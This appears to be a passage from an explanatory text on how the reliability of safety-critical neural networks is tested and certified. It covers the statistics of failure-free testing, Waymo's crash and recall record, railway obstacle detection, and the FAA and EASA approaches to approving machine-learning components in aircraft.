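A manufacturer that installs one frozen network in thousands of cars needs to know how often that network will fail. Researchers could compute part of the answer for the small ACAS Xu networks, but engineers have to run a camera network on many different inputs and count the failures. The rarer the failures, the longer the network has to run, and the time required soon becomes impractical.

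### The rule of three

Suppose a detector fails with an unknown probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, the chance of 1,000 trials without a failure is about 0.004 per cent, so such a run practically rules out a failure rate that high. If p is 1 in 1,000, as for the frozen detector in the earlier example, the chance is 37 per cent, so the same run is only weak evidence against that rate.

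Statisticians usually rule out every failure probability p that would give less than a 5 per cent chance of n trials with no failures. The upper limit on p therefore satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for hours or miles, because the chance of no failure over a time or distance T at a constant rate λ is e^(−λT).

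| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free operation needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 miss in 1,000 images | 3,000 images | Minutes on an office computer |
| At most 1 death in 100 million miles | 300 million miles | 14 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| At most 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3.4 years for 1,000 trains running nonstop |
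| At most 1 dangerous failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop |

American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, and the target for the most critical aircraft equipment is one failure per billion flight hours. The table's figures are minimums because they assume no failures during the test. A single death would raise the required distance from 300 million to about 470 million miles.

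Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Measuring the fleet's actual rate would take much longer. To know it to within 20 per cent, a company needs to observe about 96 deaths, because the random variation in a count is roughly its square root and 1.96/√96 = 0.2. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

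### A limit that applies to all software

Software engineers knew about this problem long before deep learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method could show that life-critical software meets the failure rates demanded of it. Direct testing takes too long. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove faults, still require excessive testing. Running several separately written programs and comparing their results does not solve the problem either, because the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and experiments cannot justify this assumption at such low failure rates. Showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours takes as much testing as showing that a single program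 fails that rarely.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They observed that critical requirements often exceed what engineers can build, and even more often exceed what they can demonstrate. In one of their arguments, an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After T hours without a failure, the assessor should put the chance of surviving another t hours at T/(T + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Littlewood later described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

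According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but its guidance states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

So nobody has shown by testing that conventional flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept it because reviewers can also read the code, and theorem provers can sometimes verify a program for all inputs. A neural network that processes camera images lacks the readable logic and complete specification that these methods need. Testing has the same limits for conventional software and neural networks, but a network's safety case depends on it much more.

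The difference is one of degree, because a large conventional program is also too complex for anyone to review perfectly. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that all the available kinds of evidence combined could show that a program met the strictest targets.

### Combining analysis with failure-free operation

Bayesian methods quantify what the other evidence contributes. An assessor states a degree of belief about the failure probability before operation begins, then updates it as the system runs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think expert judgement will inevitably remain part of such arguments (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011).

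A small remaining doubt can largely determine the estimated failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, the other 1 per cent is the chance that the system always fails, so before any testing the assessor can safely assume nothing better than about one failure in 100 demands. Even a short trial run without failures rules out a system that always fails.

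Zhao and colleagues use a conservative version of the method, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. The table shows how much the starting belief affects the result after 1,000 demands without a failure.

| Belief before operation | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 90% confident that there is no dangerous fault at all | 4 in 100,000 (worst case) |
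| 90% confident that at most 1 demand in 10,000 fails | 14 in 100,000 (worst case) |
| Every failure probability equally likely | 100 in 100,000 |

All three systems have the same test record, yet the first result is 25 times better than the last. An assessor might hold the first belief about a short program with a proof of correctness. Zhao and colleagues link this to "possible perfection", the idea that careful development of conventional software is best understood as evidence that its failure probability may be exactly zero.

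That belief is hard to justify for a network that classifies images. Some of its errors come from the task itself, since two people may label the same image differently, and training cannot remove them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers aim for a network that is possibly perfect apart from these errors, which leaves the assessor with something closer to the second belief.

### What an update does to the evidence

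All these calculations assume that neither the system nor its environment changes. Retraining replaces the network that drove the recorded miles. The new network will probably keep most of the old one's behaviour, but equally accurate networks can differ widely in stress tests, as the 50 ImageNet networks did on pixelated photographs.

A strict assessor would restart the mileage count at each software release, which would make the road-death target almost unreachable for a company that updates often. The driverless-taxi company Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. At five million miles a week, they would take 60 weeks to drive 300 million miles. In 2025, Waymo began replacing one faulty release 11 weeks after it came out.

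Evidence about how a company develops its software can carry over to a new release better than evidence about one earlier version. Suppose nine successive releases from the same process all met their target. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record, gives a probability of 10 in 11 that the next release will meet it too. The assessor can start with about 90 per cent confidence and strengthen it with evidence from operating the new release. Zhao and colleagues also mention an extension of their method to failure probabilities that change between versions. Both approaches depend on the new release being of the same kind as the old ones, so a major change to the software weakens them.

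Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes to compare. It uses separate tests and a safety case to decide whether a release is ready, then uses the crash record to check that this process works. The pooled record is therefore better evidence about the company's development process than about the software now in its cars.

### Waymo's crash record

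By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company publishes how many fewer crashes these cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The ranges use the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its own crash-rate intervals, and treat the human rate as known.

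| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These reductions are large, and chance does not explain them. But the ranges cover only random variation in Waymo's crashes, and the choice of human baseline may matter more. Waymo bases its human baseline on police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and raises the injury-crash count to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that drivers never report. The resulting human rate is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below the San Francisco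 baseline but would be only 66 per cent below the Phoenix baseline.

The baseline represents typical driving, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers and cars of every age. An attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day with the available mileage data. Some of its cars travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this cannot explain the similar fall in crashes in which an airbag deployed.

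The evidence is still weakest for deaths, which Waymo does not report separately. The company says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the American average. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

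The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had. There were 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there were few miles, the crash rate was 4 per cent higher.

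To make the comparison, the researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They kept only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. They could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies must report crashes but not miles. IIHS considers the federal data too poor to continuously monitor a much larger fleet.

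### Faults that appeared in service

In autumn 2025, while this record was accumulating, Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, traces the fault to a single software release. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up buses. The release, dated 20 August, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could now wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on.

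Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions. The formal recall followed in December.

The earlier miles gave no protection against this fault, because the old behaviour was harmless until another part of the software changed. Conventional software can fail in the same way, and Waymo did not say in the recall report whether the altered prediction method is a neural network. Replaying recorded school-bus encounters with the new release might have revealed the fault before any car drove with it, but only if someone had thought to run that test.

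The violations continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the wrong answer came from a person.

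In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

Four more recalls followed in 2026.

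| Recall | Vehicles | Behaviour | Waymo's initial response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Kept cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding |
| June | 3,871 | Entered closed construction zones on freeways | Restricted freeway driving |
| November | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway driving |
| November | 4,488 | Did not always stay stopped for police hand signals | Updated the software |

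The flood recall began after an empty Waymo car detected water on a 40 mph road on 20 April and drove into it at reduced speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo restricted its operations the same day, using weather controls and changes to its maps. Narrowing the operating domain is much faster than developing and validating new software, and it works even before engineers understand the fault.

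The freeway problem was harder to contain. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records the June restriction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eleven more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Nobody was hurt in these incidents. The hand-signal recall, however, followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer directing it (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

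Most of these faults barely show up in crash statistics. A car that passes a school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the crash count, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeway incidents. A fleet can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still repeat a dangerous mistake in every vehicle. Finding such mistakes requires monitoring for violations and near misses as well as crashes.

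### Testing an obstacle detector for freight trains

The same arithmetic applies to railways, though the network's task is simpler. Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, but a freight train on an open line may meet people, animals or vehicles. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a report from the University of Bremen, examines how such a train could be approved to run with no staff on board.

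In the railway design, conventional software controls the train and follows fixed rules to slow it when an obstacle appears. The design uses neural networks only for perception, so engineers can assess the rest under existing railway standards. The detection system has to keep its hazard rate below one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

Demonstrating this directly would take 30 million hours of operation, almost all of it on empty track. Testing on stored images avoids that wait. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 100 hours. The detector can then miss at most one obstacle in 100,000 and still meet the target. Engineers could demonstrate this with 300,000 independent obstacle images and no misses, which is the number of obstacles a train would meet in 30 million hours. The images are an adequate substitute only if they represent the real railway, including its weather, lighting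 and cameras, and checking that still requires trials on the line.

Ordinary random testing ignores the network's internal structure, so it might never exercise some of the network's internal behaviour. Peleska and colleagues therefore analyse the trained network layer by layer and divide the possible images into classes, each containing images that are equivalent in the network's internal calculations. They use these classes in a statistical test that estimates the remaining probability of error and its upper confidence limit. If the estimate is too high, the developers train the network further and test it again.

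By the rule of three, if one class makes up one in 10,000 images, engineers need about 30,000 random images for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. Retraining changes the weights, so they would have to work out the classes again and repeat the test for each new version.

This method supplements random testing with something like the code coverage used in conventional software. It cannot show whether the test images contain the obstacles that trains will meet. A class can also group images that the network wrongly treats alike, such as a grey boulder and a patch of fog.

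### Two channels that miss the same obstacle

Peleska and colleagues reach the required hazard rate by combining detectors. The train goes into a safe state unless all three subsystems, each with two channels, indicate that the track is clear. Their calculation indicates that cameras alone would be enough for freight trains at up to 120 km/h. They found no reliable published failure probabilities for higher speeds, and consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

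The result assumes that the channels fail independently. This assumption greatly reduces the testing required. In the earlier example, two independent channels would each need to catch only about 997 obstacles in 1,000 for the pair to miss one in 100,000. Engineers could show this with fewer than 1,000 obstacle images per channel, compared with the 300,000 needed for a single detector.

Shared misses greatly reduce the advantage of using two channels. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If a tenth of each channel's misses are shared, shared misses alone occur with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The remaining misses, if independent, coincide with probability 0.0009 × 0.0009, which adds less than one in a million.

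| Share of misses common to all channels | Two channels miss together | Three channels miss together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the channels share a tenth of their misses, adding a third channel gives almost no benefit. For a train that meets one obstacle every 100 hours, the hazard rate would be one per million hours, which is ten times the permitted limit. If the channels were independent, the rate would be a tenth of the limit.

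Besides hard inputs and shared shortcuts, fog or low sun can make learned channels fail together by affecting every camera at once. Using radar, laser scanners or infrared cameras for some channels should reduce these shared failures but not eliminate them. Peleska and colleagues say their method can assess such combinations of sensors.

Engineers can measure part of the overlap. If they show both channels 30,000 obstacles and never see a joint miss, they can rule out a joint rate above one in 10,000. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take three million obstacles without a joint miss, which is the amount of testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli raised this objection about separately written programs, and it applies equally to learned channels.

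Zhao and colleagues point to research on a different kind of pair, in which one channel is simple enough that it may have no faults. At worst, a faulty simple channel fails every time the network does. The probability that both fail is then at most the network's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is faulty. If the network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the simple channel has no faults, the pair misses at most one in 100,000. This calculation holds even if the same obstacles are difficult for both channels, but it requires a simple channel that can detect obstacles, and an obstacle on an open railway line is about as hard to specify by rules as a pedestrian.

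## A neural network submitted for cockpit approval

Nobody can show by testing that a camera-based neural network fails less than once in a billion hours, but many cockpit functions don't have to be that reliable. Aviation regulators assign software one of five design assurance levels, based on the harm its failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety.

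When Collins Aerospace, an American maker of cockpit electronics, first sought FAA approval for a neural network, it chose a level D function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilots. That altitude changes during a flight because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel and the wind varies. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, a compact network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilots can ignore the network's suggestion if it is poor.

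The network gave the cockpit no new capability. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told an industry panel that the goal of the submission was to test the certification path, and that this took more than a year of work with the FAA (Evans, 2025, in *Certifying the Future*).

### The evidence and the agreement

The FAA has no general rules for neural networks in aircraft, so it settles new questions project by project, in documents called issue papers. Collins began with a white paper that covered three subjects:

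- the network's design, intended use and operating domain
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including software tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, an accepted way of showing that a product meets the regulations. They recorded it in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment.

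The FAA held Collins's network to the same safety benchmarks as equivalent conventional software and gave it no relief for being only a small part of a larger program. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, also refuses to lower the assurance level for this reason.

An approved issue paper settles only how to demonstrate compliance. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that Recommended Cruise Level has entered service. AIN's *Collins Maps Automation Push for Flight Deck, ATC* (2026) lists automated checklists and transcribed clearances as the company's leading near-term work. There is therefore no operating record yet to compare with the test results.

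### Tracing and structural coverage

Conventional aircraft software follows the DO-178C standard, which sets 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. Much of the increase from D to C comes from checks on the program's internals. Two of these checks, tracing and structural coverage, lose most of their value for a neural network.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) treats the tracing objectives as irrelevant because nobody can link the network's weights to particular requirements. The same is true of SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

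Structural coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. At level C the tests must run every statement, and levels B and A add stricter conditions for the points where the program branches. If tests based on the requirements never run a line, engineers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the line may do something nobody asked for.

With a neural network, a single test can run all the code. Suppose the correct output always equals the input x, which lies between 0 and 10, and a trained network with two neurons calculates

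y = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 8).

A test with x = 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, which is correct. It also runs both neurons, the multiplication and the subtraction, so coverage is 100 per cent. But with x = 10 the network gives 10 − 4 = 6, which is wrong. A conventional program with this fault would probably have a separate branch for inputs above 8, and the coverage report would show that no test had run that branch.

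Engineers could count each neuron's change from zero to a positive value as a branch, which would expose the fault in this example. But in a larger network, a few tests may switch every neuron on and off and still miss almost all combinations of neuron states. Cofer concludes that coverage of a network cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

Level D software needs neither check. Cofer describes it as a "black box" that developers test against its requirements, with very little attention to how it works inside. For a level D network, he suggested adding a description of the operating domain, the training and verification data, and the basic architecture. Collins submitted something close to this. The approval shows that a network can be acceptable when nobody has to examine how it works inside, but it doesn't show what would be acceptable at level C.

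The design assurance level depends on how an aircraft uses the network. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider a network that reads airport signs from a camera. They place it at level D if it only reads the signs aloud to a pilot, level C if it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A if it guides an aircraft with no pilot. The network misreads the same signs in all three cases. They argue that the level D version can meet the existing objectives if engineers treat the training images as part of the requirements and review them accordingly.

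### What the FAA wants measured

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties that determine whether a trained network will reliably meet its requirements. It expects developers to write requirements for each property and show that the finished system meets them. The table's definitions come from Bezzecchi and colleagues, and its example requirements are invented.

| Property | Meaning | Possible requirement for a cruise-level network |
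|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Within 200 feet of the old algorithm at every data point |
| Behaviour | The outputs inside the operating domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | No recommendation if the weight entered is impossible |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Average error below 100 feet on new flights |
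| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | 95 per cent confidence that the error is below 300 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | At most 50 feet for a change of 100 kilograms |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Examples at every 100 kilograms of aircraft weight |

"Unintended" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere and covers only outputs for inputs outside the operating domain. A network can also produce an unwanted output for an ordinary input, as the aircraft detector did when it mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter.

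Three of these properties together can limit the error on untested inputs. Suppose the network is within 200 feet of the correct altitude at every tested weight, and the tested weights are 100 kilograms apart. Any other weight is then at most 50 kilograms from a tested one. If both the network's output and the correct altitude change by at most 50 feet per 100 kilograms, each can change by at most 25 feet over those 50 kilograms. The error at an untested weight is therefore at most 200 + 25 + 25 = 250 feet. Cofer lists this kind of analysis as one of the available tools; it uses a network's rate of change to limit its output between data points.

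The same reasoning works for a few inputs. Four inputs with 100 values each give 100 million combinations, and an office computer could run a small network on all of them. Because Recommended Cruise Level replaces an existing algorithm, engineers can also use that algorithm to calculate the correct answer for any combination, as the ACAS Xu researchers could with their table. The algorithm is slower than the network, so this would take longer, but it would only have to be done once.

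No one can collect complete data for a camera network. The sign reader receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2⁴⁹¹⁵² possible images. Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on machine learning, says the data must be complete but "nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement" (Adams, in *I'm Here to Learn*).

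### Learning assurance in Europe

The FAA started with individual projects, while EASA started with general guidance. The central concept in EASA's guidance is learning assurance, the planned and systematic work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished network must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle new inputs and withstand small disturbances.

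Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from aircraft requirements to detailed design and code, and the right side goes back up through tests of each part, the system and the aircraft. Learning assurance adds another V for training, and together they form a W. The work proceeds in this order:

1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operating domain.
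2. They collect data, check that the data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative, and set some aside for testing.
3. They train the network and freeze it.
4. They test the frozen network on an office computer. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer and show that it has kept its tested properties.
6. They test it as part of the complete system and then the aircraft.

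Engineers therefore verify the network twice, once after training and again on the aircraft's hardware. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) treats it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the network is moved to that hardware. The tests in step 4 find faults in the data or training before the later steps begin, but they cannot replace step 5, because the move itself can degrade a network, as happened to the one that lost nearly all its accuracy on a Qualcomm chip.

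EASA also wants developers to be able to explain the network's results to engineers looking for faults and to pilots deciding whether to follow its advice. The system must record data during operation for safety monitoring and accident investigation. EASA also asks developers to calculate a limit on how well the network's performance carries over to new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that applicants would typically do this by combining extensive tests with theoretical analysis, and that a research project is still looking for practical methods.

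At first, EASA will accept only networks that developers train offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. It separately classifies systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work together with one, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. An advisory system such as Recommended Cruise Level seems to belong in Level 1.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025 and covers Levels 1 and 2 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The comment period ended in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general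 standards to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of a new version of its concept paper, which contains the technical guidance, for a ten-week consultation. The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules). In September EASA (2026) still called it "Proposed Issue 03".

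The American and European approaches overlap more than their starting points suggest. EASA has used special conditions to handle early applications case by case, much as the FAA uses issue papers. The FAA worked with Daedalean on a camera system that guides pilots to a runway, partly to assess the W-shaped process for its own future policy (AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*).

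### The joint standard

An international committee wrote DO-178C, and the regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept it. Since 2019, another joint committee, from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a counterpart for machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

The committee first published a review of the gaps in existing standards, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The new standard itself adopts learning assurance and the W-shaped process. It leaves DO-178C in place for the ordinary software around the network and adds a layer for data, training and model verification. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue has the following limits:

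| Subject | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Learning during use | Frozen networks | Networks that keep learning |
| Training method | Supervised learning, from examples with known answers | Other methods, such as reinforcement learning |
| Assurance level | Up to level C | Levels A and B |
| Use | Aircraft with or without a crew, and air traffic control | – |
| Related subjects | – | Information security and human factors |

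The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments by April 2025. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but the standard did not come out on time. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Reports with worked examples and supporting information have a target date of June 2027, so the standard will probably appear before the material that explains how to apply it.

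One objection to the level C limit is that it treats a tiny network with four numerical inputs the same as a huge one that reads camera images. In 2023 Cofer proposed a rule under which simple networks could qualify even at level A. Their developers would follow the full learning assurance process and also justify the absence of unintended behaviour through formal proof, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. The ACAS Xu networks are small enough to analyse exhaustively, but that analysis found collisions that 1.5 million simulated encounters could easily have missed.

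The committee's reason for the limit is that machine learning is still new in aviation, and keeping it out of the most critical functions reduces the harm from unforeseen problems. A rule based on assurance level is also easier to apply than one based on complexity, which would require defining what counts as a simple network.

### Judging the process or the finished network

EASA is mainly concerned that the joint standard may not be ready in time to support the European rules. The FAA has a more basic objection, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, which is that the standard puts too much weight on how developers produce a network and too little on evaluating the network installed in the aircraft.

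Pham (2025) argues in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that a component's requirements come from the system around it and are the same whether an engineer writes the component or trains it. Verification should therefore not depend on the development method either. Ford takes a similar view, saying that Collins verifies each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety".

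Research on image classifiers supports this view. The 50 ImageNet networks differed only in their random seed, so an audit of the process would have given the same result for all of them. Only tests of each finished network could show how differently they handled pixelated photographs.

The committee argues that a controlled process, applied more rigorously where a failure would do more harm, limits development errors and unintended behaviour. Process evidence also helps reveal faults that tests are likely to miss. For example, a reviewer who asked where the chest X-ray networks' positive and negative images came from could have suspected, before training began, that the networks might learn a shortcut. At the highest levels, assessors need evidence besides tests, as they do for conventional software.

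Each side uses some of the other's evidence. Collins described its data collection and training procedure to the FAA, and one of the FAA's six properties, data completeness, concerns the data that went into the network. The joint committee calls its approach performance-based, and the W-shaped process includes tests of both the trained and the installed network. The two sides mostly disagree about which evidence should decide approval when a well-documented process produces a network with doubtful measurements, or a poorly documented one produces a network that passes every test. The X-ray and ImageNet results suggest that neither kind of evidence is enough alone for a network with complex inputs. For a cruise-level network whose inputs a computer can cover densely, measurements could supply most of the evidence for approval.

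The FAA is also supporting research on product evidence for the most critical functions. The FAA report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), by GE researchers, uses the Overarching Properties to examine a level A system. These are three conditions for any product, however it was developed: its specification captures what people need, it meets that specification, and any additional behaviour is harmless.

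### Where the validation effort rises

Engineers learn little about a network from structural coverage and tracing, so they have to do other work instead. The FAA's roadmap suggests extensive stress testing of the learned component, with additional tests of the system and the aircraft. The table compares the work for a learned component with the work for conventional software.

| Work | Change for a learned component | Where it takes place |
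|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Detailed description of the operating domain | Office |
| Data | Collection, labelling and checks | Office, or real flights |
| Trained network | Many more inputs, plus tests of sensitivity and robustness | Office computer |
| Installed network | Comparison with the trained network | Aircraft computer |
| System and aircraft | Additional tests for unexpected failures | Laboratory and aircraft |
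| Operation | Recording and review of the network's performance | In service |

Only the last three rows involve real-time testing. For a function like Recommended Cruise Level, those rows should add little, because the pilots remain in control and engineers can check most of the network's behaviour offline. Dmitriev and colleagues omitted tests with a physical camera and aircraft hardware from their level D study because they saw no significant difference from conventional software at that level.

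Cost figures are scarce. In a NASA presentation, *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) says the lack of suitable assurance makes development costs "uneconomically high", but gives no amount. Collins and the FAA do not appear to have published the cost of their project. The year or more it took is also a poor guide to later projects, because much of the work went into agreeing on a method that other developers may be able to follow.

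The sign reader gives some idea of how much effort data take. An ordinary computer running a flight simulator produced about 30 labelled images a minute, so the 500 images in the final set represent less than 20 minutes of computing. Real images were much harder to get. Dmitriev and colleagues took about 50 frames from online videos and labelled them by hand. By the rule of three, even if the network read one sign correctly in each of 50 independent frames, its error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, so the test would not quite demonstrate the required precision of 95 per cent. They later used the same frames for further training, so a fair test after that would need new ones.

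Functions that have to recognise other aircraft need far more real data. Jon Damush, the head of the avionics company uAvionix, told the same panel as Ford that engineers at Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a camera system that detects and avoids other traffic (Evans). The developers of ACAS Xa, whose decisions came from a calculated table, flew 279 scripted encounters to test a nearly finished system. The two figures are not directly comparable because the Iris flights supplied training data, but they show that a learned component can require a great deal of flying before its validation begins.

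## A camera network that steers a taxiing aircraft, watched by runtime monitors

Pilots can ignore a poor suggestion from Recommended Cruise Level, but ordinary software turns the output of TaxiNet, a research network from Boeing, directly into steering commands. Engineers at Collins Aerospace expected the network to be wrong sometimes, so they added runtime monitors, which are separate checks that run while a component is operating and report when it should not be trusted.

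Boeing developed TaxiNet for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A camera on the right wing points forward along the runway. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, called the cross-track error, and the angle between its heading and the centreline. After each image, a short hand-coded controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the line. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version with 24 layers. A similar network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has more than two million adjustable parameters.

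Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. This is much easier to specify than "recognise a pedestrian", and a tester can measure whether the aircraft meets it. The difficulty is that the same runway can produce a wide variety of images.

### Shadows, dim light and a missing line

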